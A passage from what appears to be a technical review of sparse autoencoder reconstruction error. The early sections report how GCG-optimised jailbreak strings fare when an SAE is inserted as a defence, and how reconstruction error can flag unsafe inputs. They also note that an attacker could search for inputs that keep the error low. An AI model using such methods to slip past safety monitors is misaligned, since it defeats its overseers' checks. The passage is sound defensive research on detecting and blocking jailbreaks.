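The defence was stronger when the SAE kept less of the activation. In Gemma 2 9B, strings optimised against the original model succeeded 77 per cent of the time without an SAE. With an SAE inserted, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time when it had about 310 active latents and 1 per cent when it had 11. This pattern would be expected if the attack depended on the error that the SAE discards. It would also be expected if the SAE damaged the model's ability to follow any unusual instruction, since an SAE with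 11 active latents discards much more information of every kind.

Results on harmful requests without an added string favour the second explanation. Inserting the SAE cut the average rate of harmful answers from 31 to 16 per cent, and the rate in Gemma 2 9B from 30 to 2 per cent, even though these prompts contained no attack for the SAE to remove. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, inserting the SAE raised the rate from 19 to 26 per cent.

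Saiyed and colleagues also tested the models on 1,500 jailbreak prompts from existing collections and scored the answers with three detectors. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 23 to 16 per cent according to one classifier of harmful answers, and from 45 to 41 per cent according to another, though the second drop was within the margin of error. The third detector, which checks for refusal phrases such as "I can't help", showed essentially no change, from 96 to 97 per cent, so the models did not refuse more often. If they gave fewer harmful answers, this may be because some answers became vaguer, less relevant or less competent. That would not be surprising, since even Gao and colleagues' largest SAE made GPT-4 much worse at predicting text.

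The study also argues that successful strings activate a shared set of latents. The strings had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.36 with each other and 0.09 with random texts, but random texts had a similarity of 0.33 with each other. The strings clearly activate different latents from the random texts, but they are hardly more alike as a group. In Llama, the strings overlapped with each other more than random texts did, while in Mistral they overlapped slightly less.

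The success rates may be lower partly because the search stopped too soon. With the SAE in place, GCG's gradients changed less from one round to the next and its final loss was higher. When Saiyed and colleagues tripled the number of rounds for 50 prompts, strings optimised through Llama's SAE succeeded against the original Llama 64 per cent of the time, up from 24 per cent.

A direct test would restore the original activations at only some tokens. If restoring them only at the added string made the attack work again, the error at those tokens must have contained something the attack needed. If restoring them only at the request had the same effect, the SAE had mainly been interfering with the model's processing of the request. A second test would replace the SAE's error with a random vector of the same length at every token. If this blocked attacks equally well, the defence would not depend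 on what the SAE had learned.

### Reconstruction error as a warning sign

An SAE could instead be used to flag inputs it reconstructs badly, without changing the model. This assumes that an SAE reconstructs the kinds of input it was trained on better than unfamiliar ones. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this on six language models, using SAEs trained only on activations from safe text.

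The method first sorts the safe examples into clusters with similar latents. For each cluster, it selects a subset of the latents and learns small adjustments to the encoder and decoder that lower the reconstruction error on that cluster. To score a new input, it assigns the input to the nearest cluster and measures the reconstruction error under that cluster's version of the SAE. An input scores highly if the latents that suffice for similar safe texts reconstruct it badly.

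Chen and colleagues report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An uninformative score gives 0.5. They compare the error with a score based on latents, which measures how far an input's most commonly used latents are from the cluster's average. A third score, the Mahalanobis distance, needs no SAE and measures how far an activation is from the average safe activation, allowing for how much safe activations vary in each direction. The last column gives the result for a probe trained on labelled unsafe examples.

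| Base model | SAE error | SAE latents | Mahalanobis distance | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.896 | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.912 | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.917 | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.919 | 0.900 | 0.843 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.904 | 0.856 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.794 | 0.762 | 0.756 | 0.982 |

Reconstruction error is clearly informative, but in four of the six models it scores within 0.004 of a distance measure that needs no SAE. It does noticeably better than that measure in the other two, GPT-oss 20B and Qwen2 1.5B. The probe trained with labels beats reconstruction error in all six models, so the error is mainly useful against kinds of harm for which nobody has collected examples.

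The result may not carry over to the SAEs that researchers use for interpretation. Those train on broad samples of text, which include plenty of writing about crime, weapons and deception, so harmful requests may be familiar to them. Unfamiliar text is also often harmless, and an alarm based on reconstruction error would presumably go off for rare languages and odd formatting.

Two recent studies of image classifiers use SAEs to detect unfamiliar images, but both score the latents instead of the reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compares an image's latents with the average latents of the class that the model assigns to it. On images whose subjects differed from those in the training data, this method had an average AUROC of 0.924 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for the best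 of seven other methods. For the older ResNet-50, the lead was negligible, at 0.896 against 0.893.

*Sparsity as a Key* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compares how activation is distributed among a class's most typical latents. With a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, the method wrongly accepts 41.0 per cent of unfamiliar ones, against 43.4 per cent for the best alternative. Its AUROC is slightly lower, at 0.873 against 0.876.

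These studies also indicate that latents become misleading on unfamiliar images. Oh and colleagues found that an unfamiliar image tends to activate the latents typical of the class the model wrongly assigns it to, but more weakly than real members of that class do. Karmacharya and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 label the latents and judge whether the labels of each image's most active latents fitted the image. The labels fitted unfamiliar images less often, and the gap was larger in later layers.

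Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, use the error to decide when to rely on an SAE. Their base model is CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its activation with those of class names. They steer CLIP by adding a multiple $\alpha$ of the SAE's reconstruction, minus the decoder bias $b$, to the activation:

$$x + \alpha(\hat{x} - b) = x + \alpha(x - b) - \alpha(x - \hat{x})$$

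The first added term exaggerates what distinguishes the image from an average one, which often helps CLIP classify it. The second adds the SAE's error. Because $b$ is close to the mean activation, the error term is about $\sqrt{\mathrm{FVU}}$ times as long as the first. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on three sets of images together. On CIFAR-100, which contains small everyday pictures, the FVU was about 0.21 and steering raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. On CUB-200, which contains bird photographs, the FVU was about 1.93, so the error term was about 1.4 times as long as the first, and steering lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points.

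They therefore tried switching steering off for any image whose FVU was above a cutoff. In the results below, the cutoff is set so that 99 per cent of the training images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, another everyday set, fall below it. The SAE was not trained on any of the last four sets.

| Image set | Accuracy without steering | Always steering | Steering only at low FVU | Share of images steered |
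|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 100% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.8% | 48.8% | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0.1% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8% | 45.8% | 51.9% | 7% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.5% | 79.7% | 78.8% | 24% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6% | 30.8% | 31.6% | 86% |

The rule prevents the large losses on aircraft and scenes, but on new kinds of image it is barely more accurate than never steering. Across all six sets that the SAE had not trained on, average accuracy was 55.2 per cent without steering, 53.3 per cent with constant steering and 55.4 per cent with the rule. The rule also loses most of the benefit on Caltech101, where steering helped despite the high error.

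FVU also doesn't reliably measure unfamiliarity. The SAE had been trained on CUB-200 but still reconstructed it worse than the mean activation would have, probably because CUB-200 supplied far fewer training images than the other two datasets. The SAE had not been trained on satellite images, yet 86 per cent of them passed the cutoff.

Reconstruction error measures only the parts of an activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, so an attack that combines well-represented features in an unusual way might not raise it at all. An attacker who knew the error was being monitored could also search for inputs that fool the base model while keeping the error low. The detection results above come from fixed collections of inputs, so they give little indication of how well the error would detect attacks found this way.

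## Which ordinary text is reconstructed badly

An SAE loses part of the activation on almost every token of ordinary text, and it loses much more on some tokens than on others. The size of the loss is easy to predict from the activation. Reconstruction also seems to be worse for rare tokens, long contexts and languages other than English, although the evidence on rare tokens and long contexts comes mostly from SAEs for one model, GPT-2 Small. Nobody seems to have published a ranking of the tokens that a language-model SAE reconstructs worst.

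### Predicting the size of the error

Engels and colleagues studied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear probe to 150,000 of their 247,000 activations and tested it on the other 97,000. The probe estimates the squared error directly from the activation:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 \approx a^{\top}x + c$$

For most of the SAEs, this explained between 70 and 95 per cent of the variance in squared error, with lower values in the first and last few layers.

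A linear function can predict the squared error if the missing part of the activation has a simple structure. Suppose the error consists of features for which the SAE has no latents, their directions are orthogonal, and each feature $i$ is either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$. When present, feature $i$ adds $s_i^2$ to the squared error. A linear probe that gives its direction a weight of $s_i$ also adds $s_i \times s_i$ to its prediction, so the prediction is exact, though it is less accurate for real features, which overlap and vary in strength. Engels and colleagues therefore take the probe's success as a sign that much of the error consists of features the SAE has not learned.

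Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length and the base model's loss, each explained much less than the full activation did. Only in the first few layers did the token's identity predict better than the probe. In deeper layers, a list of difficult words would therefore miss most of the pattern.

Larger SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active latents. They predicted the larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying the smaller SAE's error by a single constant. The predictions were good, but became less accurate as the difference in width grew.

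### Linear and nonlinear error

The probe predicts only the size of the error. To predict its direction as well, Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix $B$ that maps the activation to the whole error vector. This explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, with lower figures for SAEs that were wider or had more active latents. Leaving out a constant, they split the error into two parts:

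$$x - \hat{x} \;=\; \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

In the three-latent example with one active latent and all angles equally common, the best $B$ multiplies the input by 0.29. It explains only 29 per cent of the error, because $B$ is the same for every input while the error depends on which latent is active. If the activation also has a third coordinate that the dictionary does not cover, the SAE always loses that coordinate, so $B$ predicts that part of the error perfectly.

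The same reasoning applies to real SAEs. The error is an affine function of the activation within each active set, but the function differs between sets. The nonlinear error is the difference between these functions and $B$, the single map fitted across all of them.

In the circle example, the linear error only corrects reconstructions that are too short. Engels and colleagues checked whether this was also true of real SAEs. The reconstructions from Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 were about 10 per cent too short, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation. If $B$ were only correcting the length, the similarity would have been close to 1.

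In the middle layers of both Gemma models, widening the SAE at a fixed number of active latents shrank the linear error but left the nonlinear error about the same. Engels and colleagues saw this pattern even on individual tokens. Their explanation is that the linear error contains features a wider SAE would learn, while the nonlinear error contains mistakes the SAE itself introduces. If the trend continues, widening the SAE will never remove the nonlinear error at that sparsity. In some other layers, though, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width.

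To check that the parts differ in kind, they trained a new SAE on each. The parts were about equal in size, but the SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear one. Its latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are fairly small for errors that supposedly have different causes.

A test on artificial data gives stronger support. Engels and colleagues used an SAE's reconstructions as the data, so that they knew the true features, and then added noise to the SAE's input and output. Their estimate of the SAE's mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise, which imitates such mistakes, but only 0.14 with the input noise. However, the method failed on data built from random directions, so it evidently depends on some structure in real dictionaries.

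The distinction between the parts of the error matters little for the base model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues restored one part at a time, each reduced the damage to those predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

### Ranking a large corpus cheaply

These results suggest a way to find badly reconstructed text with little compute, although Engels and colleagues did not try it. A researcher could fit the probe on a modest sample, use it to rank the tokens in a much larger corpus, and run the SAE only on those with the highest predicted error. A narrow SAE could also replace the probe in selecting tokens for a wide SAE.

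How much computation a probe saves depends on the SAE's width. Running Gemma 2 2B up to its middle layer takes roughly a billion multiplications per token. An SAE with 16,384 latents adds only about 38 million, so replacing it with a probe saves very little. An SAE with a million latents adds about 2.4 billion, which the probe replaces with 2,304.

The ranking can be approximate. If predicted and actual errors followed a joint normal distribution and the probe explained 90 per cent of the variance, the 1 per cent of tokens it ranked highest would include about 99 per cent of the worst 0.1 per cent. If it explained 70 per cent of the variance, they would include about 80 per cent of those worst tokens. Real errors probably have a heavier tail, and the probe may be least accurate on the strangest inputs, so the researcher should also run the SAE on a random sample of tokens that the probe ranked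 low, to estimate how many badly reconstructed ones it missed.

It would be better to fit the probe to the normalised error $s$ than to raw squared error, which would bring back the problem of long activations. Nobody has shown that a linear probe predicts $s$ as well as it predicts raw squared error.

Nonlinear error may be a more useful score than total error for finding blind spots that a bigger dictionary won't fix. Computing it takes one extra matrix multiplication per token after the SAE has run.

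### Comparing the damage with random errors

Two errors of the same size can affect the base model very differently. In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested this on a set of SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained for GPT-2 Small. Gurnee replaced activations with their reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the original, and compared the effects on the model's predictions. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

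$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities of next token $v$ before and after the replacement. It is zero if the predictions stay the same.

The reconstructions disturbed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. Changing only the activation's length to match the reconstruction's had almost no effect, so shrinkage was not the cause. The whole distribution of KL divergences was higher, so the difference did not come from a handful of extreme tokens. The gap varied a great deal between tokens, with many reconstructions disturbing the predictions about as much as a typical random point and many others far more.

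Gurnee listed the 20 tokens with the largest average gap but found no obvious pattern among them. They looked rare, but a token's frequency did not correlate with its gap. Rare tokens tend to appear at both ends of such a list because an average over a few occurrences is noisy. The gap at one layer was most strongly related to the gap at other layers, so several SAEs seem to reconstruct some of the same tokens in context badly.

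A random point may be too easy a comparison, because many directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional activations may have little effect on the model's output. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. If the model used only half of the 768 dimensions, about half of a random change's squared length would fall in the unused ones. An SAE error of the same length that lay entirely in the used dimensions would then have about twice the effect. For this to explain a ratio of 4.5, the model would have to use only about 170 dimensions.

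For a more realistic comparison, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, subtracted one real activation from another, both taken from elsewhere in the text, and moved the original activation in that direction by the same distance as the SAE's error. Earlier work had moved the activation directly towards another real one, which also subtracts part of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction does extra damage.

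With the new comparison, the gap mostly disappeared. At layer 6, SAEs with various numbers of active latents had nearly the same effect as the realistic changes, but agreement varied a lot between layers. Engels and colleagues later wrote that the effect disappears with this baseline, a slightly stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim's results support. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports the reply. It also reports that GPT-2 is more sensitive to changes towards activations the model produces than to changes in random directions.

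SAE errors therefore don't seem unusually harmful for their size, even though they do more harm than random noise of the same size. A researcher who wants to know whether an optimised prompt's error is unusually damaging should compare it with errors on ordinary text or with differences between real activations.

### Rare tokens and long contexts

*Tokenized SAEs* tested Bloom's SAEs on single tokens, each preceded only by the start-of-text marker. In layers 5, 8 and 11, the SAEs reconstructed common tokens better than rare ones. The effect was weaker for pairs of tokens, possibly because even a rare pair often consists of two common tokens. The paper's explanation is that SAEs use much of their dictionary to memorise frequent tokens and short phrases. In the training text, some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others.

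The study then gave SAEs a lookup table with one stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, so the latents no longer had to represent the token. These SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25 per cent fewer active latents, which suggests that an ordinary SAE uses a substantial part of its capacity to represent the current token.

Gurnee's finding that frequency is unrelated to the gap is consistent with this. The gap compares errors of equal size, so rare tokens can have larger errors without having a larger gap. The two studies also used different inputs. The frequency effect was measured on single tokens without context and still needs testing on running text, where a rare word may be easy to reconstruct if the words before it determine most of the activation.

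Bloom's SAEs also reconstruct long passages badly. They were trained on sequences of 128 tokens, but GPT-2 Small accepts up to 1,024. Researchers who ran them on longer passages in 2024 found that the error and the number of active latents rose sharply after about position 128, and the base model's predictions became much worse. The problem was greatest in the early layers, while some later layers worked well until about position 200. Activations had slightly smaller norms at late positions than at early ones, so larger activations don't explain the rise in error.

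The clearest known case of bad reconstruction on ordinary text occurs far into a text, at token positions later than any in the SAE's training activations. The words come from normal web pages, and the base model can process them at these positions. Testing only the first 128 tokens would not reveal the problem.

SAEs trained on longer sequences do not fail so early. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 and gives their errors at each position in sequences of 1,024 tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, the error starts near zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens, then more and more slowly. Many transcripts that people would want to monitor are much longer than 1,024 tokens, so this test does not cover them.

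### Other languages, specialised text and chat

*Gemma Scope* also compares parts of the Pile by how much the base model's loss rises. The SAEs did best on a collection of mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, which contains European Parliament proceedings in many languages. The paper suggests that the mathematics is easy because it is formulaic, and that Europarl is hard because the SAEs trained mostly on English.

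This is evidence that language matters, but a rise in loss measures reconstruction error only indirectly. The base model may still predict the next token of formulaic text correctly from a poor reconstruction. Europarl also combines many languages, so we can't tell from its result which ones the SAEs reconstruct badly. Few studies seem to measure reconstruction error for individual languages or for program code, even though researchers increasingly want to monitor models that write code.

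*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs on text from a single domain. These explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than the general Gemma 2 SAEs, so at least some of a general SAE's error on specialised text is avoidable.

Chat is a further problem because most public SAEs are trained on a model before its developer tunes it for conversation. *Gemma Scope* tested such SAEs on 1,024 responses from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They raised the model's loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model did, but compared less well on FVU. One possible explanation, according to the paper, is that tuning adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. Such features could still matter to someone using latents to find out why a chatbot refused a request.

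*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found much larger errors when it applied an SAE trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B to activations from the tuned version. Over 549 items, the SAE explained an average of 50 per cent of the variance, and the average cosine similarity was 0.72. An earlier check in the same study gave 82 per cent and 0.90, but it used activations from the wrong layer.

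The study describes this transfer as marginal, but chat tuning may not be the only cause of the poor reconstruction. The SAE was on the model's last layer, which may also contribute. To separate the two causes, the excerpted comparison would need the untuned model's error on the same items. The latents were still useful despite the poor reconstruction. Intervening on the selected latents flipped the outcome in all 30 test cases.

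### Long activations and newer SAEs

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, report the most extreme errors on ordinary text. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on web text at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. Its explained variance was 0.77 overall. On the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, the reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals and the explained variance was −184 (an FVU of 185). Another group's SAE scored −136 on the same measure.

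Naihin and Stambler attribute this to the encoder. A latent's pre-activation grows with the length of the activation, so a long activation can switch on many latents that do not match its direction. Their SAE used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token, so long activations could also leave fewer latents for other tokens. When they made the encoder less sensitive to length, the explained variance on the longest quarter of activations rose to between 0.25 and 0.33.

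However, the overall figure is inconsistent with the figures for the longest quarter. A reconstruction 9.5 times as long as the original misses it by at least 8.5 times the original's length, so the squared error is at least 72 times the squared length. The longest quarter of the activations must contain at least a quarter of the total squared length. If 9.5 is typical for that quarter, the FVU over all tokens should be at least 18, but the reported value is 0.23. Naihin and Stambler point out that they divided by the variance within the quarter, which is small. This helps explain the −184 but not the mismatch in length. The figures may come from different sets of tokens. This SAE plausibly does badly on long activations, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

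Long activations also make it harder to compare old and new SAEs. Delisle and Tan measured the FVU of several published collections with and without the dominant direction in activation space. These are the median ratios between the FVU outside that direction and the ordinary FVU:

| Collection of SAEs | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 | 1.02–1.05 |
| SAEs for Pythia | 1.49 |
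| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |
| Qwen Scope, without the longest activations | about 1.03 |

If a Gemma Scope SAE and a Gemma Scope 2 SAE both had an FVU of 0.2, the Gemma Scope SAE would typically leave about 0.21 of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, and the Gemma Scope 2 SAE about 0.42. For Qwen Scope, leaving out about 0.8 per cent of the tokens almost eliminates the difference.

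Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released for its Gemma 3 models, addresses some weaknesses of the older SAEs. It includes SAEs for the chat versions of the models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that training penalised latents that fire very often and used a version of the Matryoshka method, in which smaller parts of the dictionary have to reconstruct the activation on their own. This method reduces feature absorption, so it should make some latents less misleading. None of these changes targets the tokens with the largest errors, and it is unclear whether those tokens are the same as in the older SAEs.

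### Comparing ordinary text with optimised prompts

Nobody can compare the reconstruction error of an optimised prompt with errors on ordinary text until someone reports that error, but existing measurements show how strict the comparison should be.

The first check is whether ordinary tokens reach an equally large error. For the SAE on the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B, an FVU of 0.5 would be unremarkable, because that is the average on the study's own items. For Bloom's SAEs, the comparison would have to use text well past position 128, where ordinary sentences already have very large errors. Almost any strange prompt would look exceptional next to short English passages.

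The far tail of the reconstruction error is still unreported. Gurnee reported the 99.9th percentile of the KL divergence, but that measures damage to predictions rather than reconstruction error. Naihin and Stambler's quarters are much too broad to show what happens on one token in 100,000. A useful study would remove massive activations, report percentiles of the normalised error up to the 99.999th, and print the worst tokens with the text around them.

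The next check is whether the prompt's activation lies in a region that ordinary text also reaches. The matrix $B$ could help, because it summarises how the SAE usually fails. Suppose $B$ explains half of the error on ordinary tokens. If it also explains about half of the error on an optimised prompt, the SAE is probably losing the same sort of information on both. If it explains almost none, the prompt has probably moved the activation somewhere unusual. This test would not be conclusive, since $B$ also leaves much of the error on ordinary text unexplained.

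For both checks, the ordinary text should include rare words and several languages. Each already seems harder for SAEs to reconstruct, so a GCG prompt that combines them might have the highest error yet without revealing a new weakness.

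## Paraphrases that lose latents and changed meanings that barely move them

Researchers can also test for misleading latents without optimised prompts, by rewriting a readable sentence and comparing its latents before and after. A rewrite that keeps the meaning often switches off many latents, while changing a number may barely alter the SAE's code (its full list of latent values). However, the studies disagree about whether a synonym should change the code, so the same result can count as a success in one study and a failure in another.

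### Similar texts that do not activate the latent

The texts that activate a latent most strongly show what it responds to, but not what it misses. A latent whose top examples are all harmful requests may stay off for many other harmful requests. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens. They define a latent's sensitivity as the share of similar texts on which it fires.

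For each latent, they searched two million tokens of ordinary text and collected 15 short extracts that activate it. They took the ten strongest examples and sampled the other five with a preference for strong activations. They gave the extracts to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, asked it for new texts of the same kind, and counted how many out of ten activated the latent. They didn't include a written label for the latent in the request, because a label that was too broad would have produced texts that shouldn't activate it.

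The main test used an SAE with about a million latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Chance does not explain this result, because if all 1,347 latents fired on 90 per cent of similar texts, only about two would score 0.5 or less on a sample of ten.

Tian and colleagues also had human raters compare 102 texts with the examples for a latent, without knowing where each text came from, to check that the generated texts were similar enough to the examples. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latent, the raters judged 79 per cent indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of the genuine examples. So most of the failures seem real, although a latent could represent something narrower than people can infer from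 15 short extracts.

Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity. The average fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million, and adjusting for how often latents fire did not remove the decline. Tian and colleagues report the same trend in seven types of smaller SAE. But their appendix lists those SAEs as averaging about 0.98 at every width after filtering, so any decline in them must be small.

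The filtering probably makes all these averages too high. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples in the two million tokens. They also excluded latents that failed on more than a tenth of their own examples after shortening, which removed 51 per cent of latents at the narrowest width and 79 per cent at the widest. Some of those latents may need a longer context, but others may be unreliable.

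### Two latents changing rank

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* applies a stricter test, in which GPT-4o paraphrased each text and people checked that the paraphrase kept the meaning of the whole text. Sensitivity here is the probability that a latent active on the original is also active on the paraphrase.

The main SAEs use TopK on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. A latent counts as common if it fires on at least half of all activations and rare if it fires on 0.5 to 5 per cent. In the SAE with 3,072 latents and 32 kept by TopK, rare latents had a sensitivity of 0.650. With 12,288 latents and 128 kept, this fell to 0.585. Common latents had a sensitivity above 0.95 in both SAEs.

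Varying the two numbers separately showed that the number of latents kept, $k$, was responsible. Average sensitivity stayed between 0.57 and 0.59 across the three widths tested, but it fell steadily as $k$ rose:

| Latents kept | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a crowded cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

A cutoff is crowded when the last latent selected is less than 0.01 above the first one rejected. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so an SAE chosen for low error would tend to have less stable rare latents.

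The explanation is that TopK compares latents with each other. Let $a_i(x)$ be latent $i$'s pre-activation on activation $x$, and let $c_i(x)$ be the $k$th largest pre-activation among the other latents. The latent's margin is

$$m_i(x) = a_i(x) - c_i(x)$$

TopK selects the latent only if the margin is positive. A paraphrase can make the margin negative by lowering the latent's pre-activation, raising a competing latent's, or both.

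Suppose an SAE keeps three latents, and a sentence about a court case gives these pre-activations:

| Latent | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 4.00 | 3.90 |
| Money | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| Fraud | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Bribery | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The "fraud" latent takes the last place on the original with a margin of 0.02. Its pre-activation falls by only 3 per cent on the paraphrase, but "bribery" overtakes it and the margin becomes −0.04. Someone monitoring the "fraud" latent would see it switch off. If the four directions are orthogonal and the activation is exactly their sum, the squared error is 1.00 on the original and 0.98 on the paraphrase. This failure therefore can't be detected from the reconstruction error, unlike the badly reconstructed tokens in some ordinary text.

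The margin on the original text predicts which latents drop out after a paraphrase. The study sorted about 37,800 cases by margin into eight groups of equal size. In the group closest to the cutoff, 94 per cent of latents dropped out, compared with 0.6 per cent in the group farthest from it. Overall, about half dropped out.

If paraphrases raised and lowered margins equally often, latents right at the cutoff would drop out about half the time. The 94 per cent dropout rate suggests that their margins usually shrink, and in the closest group the average rank fell from 120th to 156th. This makes sense, because a latent that only just reaches the top 128 of 12,288 on one text is probably there partly by luck.

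The study reports an AUROC of 0.728 for predicting dropouts from the margin, but the rates in the eight groups imply about 0.90. The figures may differ because the groups seem to include every latent that TopK selects, even those that were never active. These SAEs apply a ReLU after TopK, and with $k = 128$ the last latents selected often have negative pre-activations, which the ReLU sets to zero. When the cutoff is negative, an active latent switches off because it falls below zero, not because other latents exceeded it. The study distinguishes these two causes but does not seem to report how often each occurs.

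A JumpReLU latent does not have to outrank other latents to be active, but it can still be close to its threshold. In a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 62 per cent of the latents nearest their thresholds became inactive after a paraphrase, compared with 1.5 per cent of those farthest above their thresholds.

### Why rare latents drop out, and how firm the evidence is

Rare latents are less sensitive because many are only just above the cutoff when they fire, whereas common latents tend to be well above it. But this pattern depends on training. With 12,288 latents trained on 1 million tokens instead of 10 million, rare latents had a sensitivity of 0.75 and medium-frequency latents only 0.66. The averages also exclude latents that fire on less than 0.5 per cent of activations, about three quarters of all latents that ever fire. This group probably includes many of the specialised latents that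 researchers hope to gain from a wider dictionary.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite. At a fixed width, their SAEs with more active latents had slightly higher sensitivity. This may be because their examples favour strong activations, while the paraphrase study counts every active latent, however weak. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 adds as many as 96 weaker latents per text, which lowers the average even if the strongest 32 are as stable as before. Following the same strong latents as $k$ grows would show whether a larger $k$ makes individual latents less reliable.

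The paraphrase study also feeds the SAE the average of the activations of all the tokens in a text, up to 64 of them, although the SAE was trained on single tokens. An average contains weak traces of everything in the text, so averaging alone could put many latents near the cutoff. Comparing single tokens would be closer to how people use SAEs.

### A repair that trains on paraphrases

The proposed repair adds a term to the training loss. Let $x$ be the original and $x'$ its paraphrase. The term looks at each latent $i$ that is active on $x$ and compares its pre-activation on $x'$ with a smooth average of the $R$ latents just below the cutoff there:

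$$\lambda\,\max\big(0,\; \gamma - a_i(x') + B(x')\big), \qquad B(x') = \log\frac{1}{R}\sum_{j} e^{a_j(x')}$$

The sum runs over those $R$ latents, and $\gamma$ is the lead the latent should have over them. The penalty is zero once the latent has that lead. The best version used $R = 8$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.004$.

On 1,712 new pairs, the repair raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555, while mean squared error rose only slightly, from 0.880 to 0.888. A simpler method, which widened the gap at the cutoff for every text, quadrupled the error and lowered sensitivity. The repair was much less useful on other models, raising sensitivity from 0.929 to 0.946 on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and lowering it slightly on Gemma 2 9B, from 0.647 to 0.639.

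The gain on GPT-2 may be smaller than it looks. The study checked whether latents active on one text were also active on the paraphrase of a different text, where most of them should be off. The repair raised activation on the correct paraphrase by 6.5 percentage points and on the wrong one by 5.5, so only about one point of the gain is specific to texts with the same meaning. The rest seems to come from latents that fire more readily on any text.

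### Changed meanings that barely move the code

*A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (Balogh, 2026) studied the reverse problem, in which an important change to the text has little effect on the code. For example, "3 doses" might become "8 doses" in a hospital record. Balogh wrote or generated 600 sentence pairs in 16 families, each with one kind of change, such as a different number, an added "not", a synonym, a typo, or "left" in place of "right".

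If $h_i$ is the code for the original sentence in pair $i$ and $h_i'$ the code for the changed one, the relative response is

$$D_i = \frac{\|h_i' - h_i\|_2}{\|h_i\|_2}$$

A response of 0.02 means that the code moved by 2 per cent of its length. Balogh takes both codes at the last token of the sentence and summarises each family in two ways. One is the mean of its lowest fifth of responses. The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

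$$V = \frac{1}{K^2\,\bar{D}}\;\sum_{i<j} |D_i - D_j|$$

Here $K$ is the number of sentence pairs, $\bar{D}$ is their mean response, and the sum adds the gaps between every two responses. Suppose five pairs have responses of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.30. The lowest fifth is 0.02 and the Gini coefficient is 0.48. If all five became 0.10, the coefficient would be zero and the lowest fifth would rise to 0.10. But the coefficient would also be zero if all five fell to 0.01, even though the SAE would then respond less to every change. Balogh therefore reports the lowest fifth as well.

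Training adds a multiple of the Gini coefficient to the SAE's usual loss and leaves the base model unchanged. Compared with standard SAEs, this produced the following changes, averaged over three training runs:
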